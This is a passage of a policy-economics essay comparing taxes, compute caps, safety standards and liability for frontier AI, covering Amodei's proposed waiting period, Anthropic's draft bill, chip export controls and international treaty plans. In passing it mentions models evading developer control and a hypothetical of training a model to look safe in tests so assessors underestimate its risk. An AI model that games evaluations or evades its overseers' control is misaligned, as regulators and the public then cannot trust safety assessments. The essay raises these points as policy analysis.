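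Westover has two main objections. The first is that a company can cause harm without releasing a dangerous model. A spy could steal its algorithms and use them elsewhere, even if the company never builds anything dangerous. The second is that waiting until a model is nearly dangerous is risky when nobody knows how quickly the company could stop, and it leaves little time to reach an agreement with other countries.

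The second is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover therefore expects them to approve dangerous models, a form of regulatory capture that would benefit the companies even more than the kind Sacks complains about.

This conclusion depends on the auditors being weak. If no compelling safety case exists, strict auditors would reject every sufficiently capable model, and the requirement would amount to a ban. Westover mentions that such a rule might pause AI for too long, but treats this as the lesser worry. That seems right given the money at stake. Lifland shares many of these doubts but still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks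 against their own benefits.

Westover prefers limits on inputs, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, or capping research compute at 10% of what companies spend on all compute at the end of 2026, or even at zero. These limits don't require anyone to judge a model's safety. But Westover presents them as a stopgap, and they're hard to defend as more than that because they wouldn't reward a company for making its models safer.

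### What a standard leaves out

A test may miss what matters, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specifies how they would override state laws in far more detail than it specifies the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. Most of these don't exist yet. Westover adds that a company has less reason to run a test if a bad result could stop its work, particularly if the model might do something alarming during the test.

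A developer that passes also pays nothing for the risk that remains. With the cheap safeguard in the example above, each of the 9.5 units still does 4 of damage, for a total of 38. Because developers don't pay for this damage, they keep adding units until the last is worth almost nothing to them. Adding a tax of 4 per unit removes two units and raises the net gain by 4.

Liability could make companies pay for part of the remaining risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that regulation should add to existing liability, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But Amodei wants liability only for negligence, so a careful company would still pay nothing.

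Growth in total activity can also cancel out a safeguard's benefit. If the amount of AI quadruples each year, it doubles in six months, which offsets a halving of the risk per unit. To keep total risk constant, developers would have to cut the risk per unit by three-quarters every year, and a fixed standard doesn't require that.

Required safeguards can also become less protective as models improve. Suppose the law requires a filter that stops 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If the next model is more capable in biology, the filter may still stop 99%, but each request that gets through does more harm. A regulator can raise the required percentage if it notices in time. Requiring a specific method is worse in this respect, because developers have to keep using it after someone finds a better one.

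### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules in force or under discussion are standards, and some only supply information:

| Source of the rule | Element | Kind of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and security | Standard | Law |
| SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Standard that the developer writes | Law |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Reporting serious incidents | Neither | Law |
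| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Standard | Voluntary |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments | Neither | Proposed |
| Amodei's plan | Testing and auditing | Standard | Proposed |
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators | Neither, but they help enforce the rest | Proposed |
| Amodei's plan | Speed limit: a wait of 60 to 90 days | Quantity limit | Proposed |
| Amodei's plan | Pacing, by blocking models whose safety lags | Standard | Proposed |
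| Anthropic's pledge | A wait of 14 days | Quantity limit | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Blocking models that could do extreme harm | Standard | Proposed |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable, so these duties are closer to required methods than to a performance standard.

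SB 53 is weaker. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. The developer writes the framework itself, so it can comply easily by promising little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic supports state laws of this kind but considers transparency alone no longer sufficient.

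The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that checks them again, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed.

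These are sensible methods, and the outside auditor would be an improvement for a company that has none. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and TechSpot found no mention of penalties (*Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success.

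### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei opposes stopping AI development, but thinks it has to slow down at this stage. Four of the five principles in his November plan concern how carefully companies build. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

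The remaining principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. If models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, this would keep the models used for research about two to three and a half points behind the newest one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

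Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. This is shorter than the wait Amodei recommends, but Anthropic may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems.

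Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI goes through six more generations once it can improve itself. Six waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because a company can keep using its older models during each wait. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the automation of research by two weeks and that of white-collar work by four, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. In his model, the six-week training delay sets progress back by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

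By comparison, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They and Lifland belong to the same group and favour such caps, so the comparison isn't neutral. But a cap would plausibly cause a longer delay than a short wait, because it slows all of a company's capability research, while a short wait only keeps the newest model out of that research.

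### Who has to prove the danger?

In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed duties for developers, and a confidential draft bill based on them leaked in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it might do at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

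The $1 billion threshold is low enough to include the catastrophes that matter most here, since a $100 trillion disaster is 100,000 times larger. But it only sets how large the harm must be, and a regulator also needs to know how probable it must be. A model with an even chance of doing $900 million of damage falls below the threshold, even though its expected harm is $450 million. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 billion of damage might meet it, even though its expected harm is only $1,000.

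Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft lets companies pay evaluators if this doesn't affect their independence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a stricter June framework, in which evaluators would have no financial ties to the company and would be assigned, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. If each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are unrelated, a company that tries all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will pass it.

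The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other part of the government could suspend the model. This protects companies from the kind of secret decisions that the Center for American Progress criticises, but it means the government has to prove that the model is dangerous. Under a safety case, the developer has to prove that it is safe. Suppose evaluators can show that, out of ten models, two are safe and one is dangerous, but can't tell about the other seven. The draft bill would block only the dangerous model, while a safety-case rule would also block the seven uncertain ones.

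## Which rules encourage safer technology?

A rule encourages inventions that reduce whatever it measures. This is welcome for carbon, because firms pay less carbon tax by emitting less carbon. For AI, the effect depends on what the rule measures. A tax or cap on compute rewards developers for getting more capability out of each operation, which can make AI more dangerous, while a charge on risk rewards safety research.

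### Cleaner technology under a tax, a cap and a standard

In an example with ordinary pollution, an industry has many small, identical firms, each emitting E units. With the usual numbers, each firm emits 10 units if there is no rule. A tax of 8, tradable permits for 6 units per firm, or a fixed limit of 6 per firm would each reduce that to 6. Then someone invents a filter that halves the cost of every cut in pollution.

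Under the tax, a firm with the filter cuts its pollution to 2 units. Its abatement costs rise from 16 to 32, but its tax bill falls from 48 to 16, so it saves 16. It saves this much however many other firms install the filter, because the tax stays at 8.

Under tradable permits, the first firm to install the filter also saves 16. But firms with filters need fewer permits, so the permit price falls as the filter spreads, while total pollution stays the same. When almost every firm has a filter, the price is 4, and the last firm saves only 4 by installing one. Under the fixed limit, each firm saves 8 and has no reason to cut pollution below 6 units, no matter how cheaply it could do so.

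How many firms install the filter depends on its price. With gentle damage (d = 1), the shares are:

| Cost of a filter | Best share of firms | Tax of 8 | Permits | Limit of 6 per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 46% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

Requate (2005) surveys the research in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* and finds the same pattern. Taxes give firms the strongest incentive to adopt a new technology, and either permits or standards give the weakest. Some earlier economists ranked auctioned permits first because they added up the whole industry's savings rather than considering what one more firm would gain by adopting the technology.

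An incentive to adopt safer technology can be too strong. In the second row, the tax leads every firm to buy a filter, though fewer than half of them should. *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology* (Requate and Unold, 2001) shows that, in general, if the regulator fixed its target before the technology existed, taxes lead to too much investment and permits to too little.

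### Technology that makes activity swing

Rules also affect which technology firms choose. Storrøsten (2023), in *Emission regulation*, models firms that choose their technology before they know their costs or the demand for their product. If marginal damage rises with total emissions, firms make the best choice for society only under a fixed cap. Under a tax, or a hybrid in which the supply of permits rises with their price, they spend too much on flexibility.

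An AI developer could buy flexibility by reserving spare data-centre capacity, so that it can train more when a breakthrough makes training more valuable. Suppose this lowers b from 2 to 1 without changing the value of the first six units. Under the tax of 8, activity then swings by 4 in either direction instead of 2. With gentle damage, the developer gains 4 on average, but the wider swings do 6 more damage to everyone else, which cancels the tax's usual advantage of 2 over the cap.

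Under a cap, a developer bears the cost of being unable to expand in a boom, so it has the right incentives when deciding whether to buy flexibility. Storrøsten would tax investment in technologies that make emissions fluctuate, but warns that a subsidy might be the right policy under a different cost structure. A hybrid can also be worthwhile even though it leads to worse technology. An earlier paper by Storrøsten found that total investment may be higher under a tax than under a cap, or the reverse.

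### An efficiency project or a safety project?

Unlike a firm that finds a way to pollute less, a firm that finds a way to use less compute has not necessarily reduced the harm it could cause. It may have made the same dangerous model for less money, or a more dangerous one for the same money.

Suppose a developer can afford one of two projects, each costing 10. The efficiency project doubles the effective compute it gets from each unit of compute. The safety project halves the expected harm from each unit of effective compute, which is 8 at the start (with d = 0). Another unit of effective compute is worth 20 − 2E to the developer as usual, and the cost of chips is left out. The gains below are before paying for the project:

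| Rule | Gain from efficiency project | Gain from safety project | Developer's choice | Expected harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 8 per unit of compute | 28 | 0 | Efficiency | 64 |
| Cap of 6 units of compute | 16 | 0 | Efficiency | 80 |
| Tax equal to expected harm | 0 | 28 | Safety | 32 |
| Ceiling of 48 on expected harm | 0 | 16 | Safety | 40 |
| Standard of at most 4 of harm per unit | 0 | 100 | Safety | 40 |

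Under the first four rules, expected harm is 48 before the efficiency project. With the compute tax, the project cuts the charge on each effective unit from 8 to 4, so the developer expands from 6 effective units to 8. The developer's private value rises by 12 but expected harm rises by 16, so society is worse off even before counting the project's cost. With the cap of 6 units, the project lets the developer use up to 12 effective units, which is more than it wants, so expected harm rises to its level with no rule.

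The standard gives the largest reward because a developer that fails it can't operate. But it doesn't reward improvements beyond the required level. If a further project cut the harm per unit from 4 to 2, the developer would gain nothing under the standard but would pay less under the tax on expected harm.

Christoph's risk-weighted permits fall between the two kinds of base. Either project would halve the permits a given model needs, so the developer would gain 28 from either at a permit price of 8. The permits would favour safety only if the evaluators raised the multiplier for any run that used a more efficient algorithm.

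The charge on risk still depends on a sound estimate. Suppose a third project trains the model to behave well in the tests, which halves the assessors' estimate without making the model safer. The developer gains the same 28 and expands to 8 units, and the true harm rises to 64, as it did with the efficiency project under the compute tax. A regulator with poor assessors may therefore get no more safety from a charge on risk than from a charge on compute.

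None of these rules pays a developer for safety methods that its rivals use. That gap matters less for pollution, where the inventor often sells equipment to the polluters. Requate cites a finding that the machinery industry developed 81% of inventions for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5% of them. AI developers mostly invent for their own use. A safety method that one laboratory publishes might lower the risk from all the others, so there is good reason to fund such research directly, whatever the tax or cap.

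### Scarce chips in China

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions work somewhat like a cap on compute for Chinese developers, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether a cap makes developers more efficient.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to make do with less computing. Bornstein and Bedi use the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case study of how scarcity rewards efficiency. DeepSeek built models that activate only some of their parts at a time and compress the memory they need to keep track of a text.

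The boldest estimate comes from American AI specialists who visited 14 Chinese companies. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of the trip, reports that China had an eighth of America's usable AI compute, but its models were only six to eight months behind. The visitors calculated that Chinese laboratories got four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict. Taken at face value, this made China's compute equivalent to between a half and seven-eighths of America's. If scarcity caused the entire gain, a cap that removed seven-eighths of developers' compute would remove at most half of their effective compute.

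But scarcity can't have caused all of it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that DeepSeek had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, and that its efficiency gains may stem from those chips. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the trading firm it grew out of, which had long worked on getting more out of its computers. Kyle Chan, also in testimony to Congress, listed a shortage of capital alongside the shortage of chips. That explanation fits start-ups better than DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the chip embargo was a problem but money never had been.

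Copying is a bigger complication. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can cut the compute needed several-fold. If it cut compute threefold, everything else would account for only a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 in a fourfold to sevenfold efficiency gain. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of distillation on an industrial scale, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Companies that copy should need fewer experiments of their own, but Epoch AI found that only MiniMax's spending fits this idea, while Z.ai's doesn't.

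Algorithms were also improving before the controls. The Wire China reports that, over the long run, the compute needed has halved every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Tom's Hardware reports a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and its Kimi K3 of July 2026, about a year apart. That is no faster than the old trend, but the figure covers only changes in the model's design, so Moonshot's total gain may have been larger.

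Epoch AI doubts that laboratories short of compute invent faster. Such laboratories have more reason to try risky ideas that would save compute, but testing ideas also takes compute, and AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Laboratories with plenty of compute produced the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the first reasoning models. This is encouraging for a cap on research compute, because the cap would make efficiency more valuable but also harder to discover. A cap on final training runs alone would let developers spend as much as they liked on looking for ways around it.

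The newest evidence suggests that efficiency doesn't make up for a severe shortage of computing power. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced another rule, while American developers clamped down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The average gap since 2023 was seven months, according to Epoch AI, so even a nine-month gap would be within the range of the past few years.

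A cap on every frontier developer would probably lead to smaller efficiency gains than these figures suggest, because no developer would be far ahead for the others to copy.

### When should the regulator tighten the rule?

A regulator that tightens its rule after every advance, which economists call ratcheting, takes away the reward for making one. Under the ceiling of 48 on expected harm, the safety project costs 10 and earns 16. If the regulator responds by halving the ceiling to 24, the developer is back to 6 units and has spent 10 for nothing. A developer that expects this won't start the project, or will keep its discovery quiet.

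Ratcheting can be useful with a cap on compute because it removes the reward for efficiency. If the regulator halves the cap from 6 to 3 after the efficiency project, the developer is back to 6 effective units and has wasted the 10 it spent on the project. So the regulator should promise to tighten after gains in efficiency, and promise not to tighten too soon after gains in safety.

The first promise works only if each developer's limit depends on its own efficiency. Suppose five developers have 6 units of compute each, and one doubles its efficiency. To bring total effective compute back to 30, the regulator cuts each developer to 5 units. The inventor now has 10 effective units and still gains 16, while each rival loses 9. A common limit would therefore make the race for efficiency worse. Individual limits avoid that, but they give developers a reason to hide their best algorithms, so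 auditors would need to see the training code.

A tax on expected harm needs less revision. Requate reports a result by Kennedy and Laplante that if every unit does the same harm, the regulator has no reason to change the tax after an invention. If each additional unit does more harm than the last and there are only a few firms, the regulator does have a reason. A large firm can then lower its own future tax rate by adopting a cleaner technology that reduces marginal damage, so it invests too much. Under permits, such firms invest too little.

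The regulator could instead keep to a schedule announced years ahead, like the compute cap that falls by two-thirds a year. Developers would keep the whole reward for their inventions, because their discoveries wouldn't change the schedule. This encourages safety research, but it also rewards efficiency gains, and the schedule can't adjust to surprises. A regulator with full discretion can correct the cap each year, but developers then can't count on keeping the benefit of anything they invent.

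A formula announced in advance seems better than either. In a model by Requate, a single inventor sells a cleaner technology to many polluters, and the best of the policies compared is a menu of tax rates, one for each research outcome. An AI regulator could similarly commit to lowering a developer's compute limit in line with measured gains in its efficiency, and to keeping its risk ceiling unchanged for three years after a safety advance. If the safety project cost 40 and earned 16 a year, it would be worthwhile with a three-year guarantee but not with a one-year guarantee. The regulator would still need the power to break the guarantee if the advance turned out not to work.

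Developers also have to believe that the government will enforce the rule. Requate describes a model by Gersbach and Glazer in which the regulator would rather tolerate pollution than lose the industry's output, and the firms know this, so none of them invests in cleaner technology. AI developers could likewise choose not to invest in meeting a demanding safety standard, since a government might be unwilling to shut down the whole industry if no company met it. The threat of a shutdown becomes believable once one developer meets the standard, because the government can then stop the others without losing AI altogether.

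## Should countries agree on a tax or on a cap?

Countries should probably agree to cap large training runs, because a cap is easier for inspectors to check than a tax and also restrains governments' own projects. A common tax would be easier to negotiate in one respect, because countries would not have to divide it among themselves. Neither would achieve much if a country that could build the most dangerous models did not join.

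### One price for everybody

A country deciding how strictly to regulate AI is much like a developer, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Suppose ten identical countries share the activity in the model, with gentle damage (d = 1), and each suffers a tenth of the harm. If each sets its own tax and counts only the harm to itself, it charges about 1.1 per unit. Total activity is then 9.4, only slightly less than the 10 that developers would choose with no rule. But if the ten must choose one common tax, each would bear a tenth of the cost of cutting activity and get a tenth of the benefit, so each wants the tax that is best for the world, which is 8.

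Weitzman made this argument about carbon in his later work. A government that holds out for a low common price protects its own industry, but it also gets less restraint from every other country. In talks about national limits, it would want a loose limit for itself and tight ones for the rest. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, also preferred an agreement on a carbon price. Each government keeps the revenue it collects, so no money has to cross a border. Under a global cap of 6, governments would first have to divide up permits worth 48.

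The argument is weaker for AI because countries are less alike. Every country emits carbon, but nearly all the frontier developers are in the United States and China. A country with no frontier developers loses little from a very high tax and might well vote for one. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, would bear nearly all the cost.

A government can also offset a tax with subsidies. If it taxes each unit at 8 but gives developers an electricity discount worth 5 per unit, they act as if the tax were 3 and do 8.5 units instead of 6. Foreign inspectors would have to look for such help in power contracts, tax breaks and loans from state banks. A tax also does little to restrain a government's own AI projects, because when an army pays a tax to the treasury, the money stays within the government.

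### A limit that inspectors can check

A subsidy can't raise a limit on operations. A large training run also needs many chips and a lot of electricity. A United Nations advisory board reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Haydn Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

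A limit on the size of each training run also avoids much of the dispute over national shares. A limit of 10²⁵ operations per run, for example, would apply equally to every country, as a common tax rate does. It wouldn't limit the number of runs, but that matters less if the main danger comes from the most capable model. Countries could enforce the limit in different ways, one with permits and another with direct orders.

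It is easier to see a data centre than to know what its chips are doing. The United Nations board describes meters that would measure a chip's power use and its communication with other chips, and would reveal tampering, but couldn't show what the chip was computing. Rival governments could also build and guard data centres together. Experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build the checks into the chips themselves. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach large-scale production, while pessimists think it is impossible.

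*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main treaty proposals all depend on technology that isn't yet good enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It describes workable ways to verify some agreements, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on training in large data centres is therefore a more realistic aim than a limit on every military use of AI.

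### Unequal partners

A country that regulates separately may prefer a different instrument from the one that is best for the world. In the steep case (d = 6), a cap is better for the world by 8. But a country that suffers a tenth of the damage, and counts only that share, faces a slope of 0.6, so its W is 0.3 instead of 3. For that country, a tax is better than a cap by 2.8, and it would set the tax low.

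Berreby and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of two economies that share a pollutant. Each economy chooses its policy in its own interest, knowing how the other responds. In their main simulation for carbon, a small economy prefers a tax and its large partner prefers a quota, while two economies of similar size both choose quotas. If one partner uses a tax, the other prefers a quota more strongly, because the tax makes the future total of the pollutant less certain.

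Fast adoption of new technology favours a tax, as in Karp and Traeger's analysis. The main simulation assumes that firms adopt a quarter of each innovation in the period when it appears. If they adopted nearly all of it, as AI developers might, both economies would choose taxes.

The result about size is harder to apply to AI. In the model, a small economy emits less and also suffers less. A country with an eighth of America's compute could suffer just as much from an AI catastrophe, so it might care about a strict limit as much as the United States does. Berreby and colleagues also leave out trade between the two economies, but the chip trade is one of the main ways countries could influence each other's AI.

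### The country that stays out

If a country with a tenth of the world's carbon emissions ignores a climate treaty, the treaty can still cover the other nine-tenths. An AI agreement may be more fragile. Suppose five countries each have a 5% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, for a total risk of 22.6%. If all five cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 4.9%. If four do so and the fifth does not, the total is 8.7%, so most of the gain remains. But if chips, researchers and customers move to the fifth country and its risk rises to 20%, the total is 23.2%, slightly more than with no agreement.

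How much a country outside the agreement speeds up depends on whether it can make progress without copying others. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. This makes it less risky for the United States to act first, but only until Chinese developers catch up.

An agreement can also penalise outsiders. Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. For AI, the obvious penalty is refusing to sell chips to outsiders.

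### An experiment with poker chips

Countries might not need penalties if they knew exactly where disaster began. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everybody else has done just enough to avoid a terrible loss, a country that breaks its promise brings the loss on itself as well, so it has its own reason to keep the promise.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every member received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold.

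Each group had only 100 cheap poker chips, and the threshold was 150 on average, so the students had to buy expensive chips to be safe. They first announced non-binding pledges and then contributed once. Some groups knew the threshold was 150, while the others knew only the range from which a computer would randomly draw it afterwards.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
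|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted the break between the second and third rows. An expensive poker chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the range is R wide and the others do their part, one more poker chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. That is worth the cost only if

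15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

The second row has a range of 10 and the third a range of 20. When the range is above 15.8, each student does better by letting the others pay, even though the group would still gain from full cooperation.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not undermine cooperation in an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Governments could therefore disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still cooperate, provided they roughly agreed on the threshold at which it would begin. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

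The dividing line depends on the stakes, so the experiment doesn't show that ten or twenty points of uncertainty would ruin an AI agreement. Suppose a country would lose $20 trillion in a catastrophe and gain $200 billion from one more point of capability on Epoch's index. The same calculation then puts the dividing line at 100 points, or about seven years of progress at 14 points a year. If the extra point were worth $1 trillion, perhaps because it might decide a race, the line would be at 20 points, or less than a year and a half of progress. A government that thinks it is in such a race is therefore much less likely to hold back.

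AI is also harder than the experiment in one way, because a country can't make up for a dangerous model that another country has already built the way a student could make up for somebody else's missing poker chips. Governments can use inspectors and penalties, which the students, who played once for small sums, didn't have. Governments would need both under a compute limit, because a country that exceeds an agreed number of operations doesn't automatically suffer a disaster.

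### Four plans

The institutions Belfield proposed in a July 2025 paper would treat outsiders very differently from Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also aims to delay superintelligence, but it sets much lower limits on unmonitored chips than *AI 2040* does.

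| Plan | Main rule | How inspectors would check | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | No AI system above 10²⁴ operations | Governments report their own large clusters, and negotiate inspections later | No penalty |
| Belfield's institutions | National rules that an international agency monitors | Chip registry, random audits, data-centre inspections | No imports of advanced chips |
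| Plan A | Joint American and Chinese regulation | Audited data centres that hold nearly all chips | Control of the chip supply would limit them |
| The 2025 draft agreement | No superintelligence until developers can build it safely | Monitored sites for all but the smallest clusters | Would join after the United States and China had begun |

Miotti's treaty has the simplest rule but the weakest enforcement. Its limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded it twentyfold. The treaty also bans possessing or using models above the limit, so companies would have to switch off nearly all the leading ones. It would take effect 60 days after two countries ratify it, and they needn't be the United States and China. Any member could leave with six months' notice. Members would report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council,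 where the United States and China each have a veto.

To account for better algorithms, the treaty's members would meet at least once a year to review the limit, and would expect to lower it over time. Developers could continue between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations if they showed that they were following safety rules.

Belfield's plan gives countries a much better reason to join, because only countries whose rules passed inspection could import the newest chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's rules. Inspectors could track chips by serial number from the factory onwards. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip being used for an undeclared run might not respond in time.

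But a ban on chip imports is a weak threat to a country that can make its own good chips. Belfield also accepts that the plan makes much less sense if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to spread a training run over many sites, and that it may take years or decades to build. Decades would be far too long at the pace of AI in 2026.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal. Each country could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), auditors would track 98.5% of chips, using technology that would take one to two years to develop. AI would improve rapidly in the early 2030s and then pause at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on making it safe. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to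 gather enough untracked compute to get around it.

If 98.5% of chips were tracked and the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 300,000 would be untracked. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. They would have to be in one place or well connected, which would make them easier to find, and an official project with most of the world's chips would stay far ahead of any secret project using them. So tracking 98.5% of chips might be enough to prevent a secret project from overtaking the official one, but not to keep everybody below a fixed limit.

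The 2025 draft agreement deals with this by covering any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At the same speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would therefore have to watch thousands of ordinary computing sites. The draft acknowledges that the agreement would also give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

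### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of these plans was close to becoming law. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Lifland and colleagues). The signatories didn't propose a particular tax or cap.

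US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough. Before the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined a new dialogue on superintelligence. It would let the two governments share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the proposed dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

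In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

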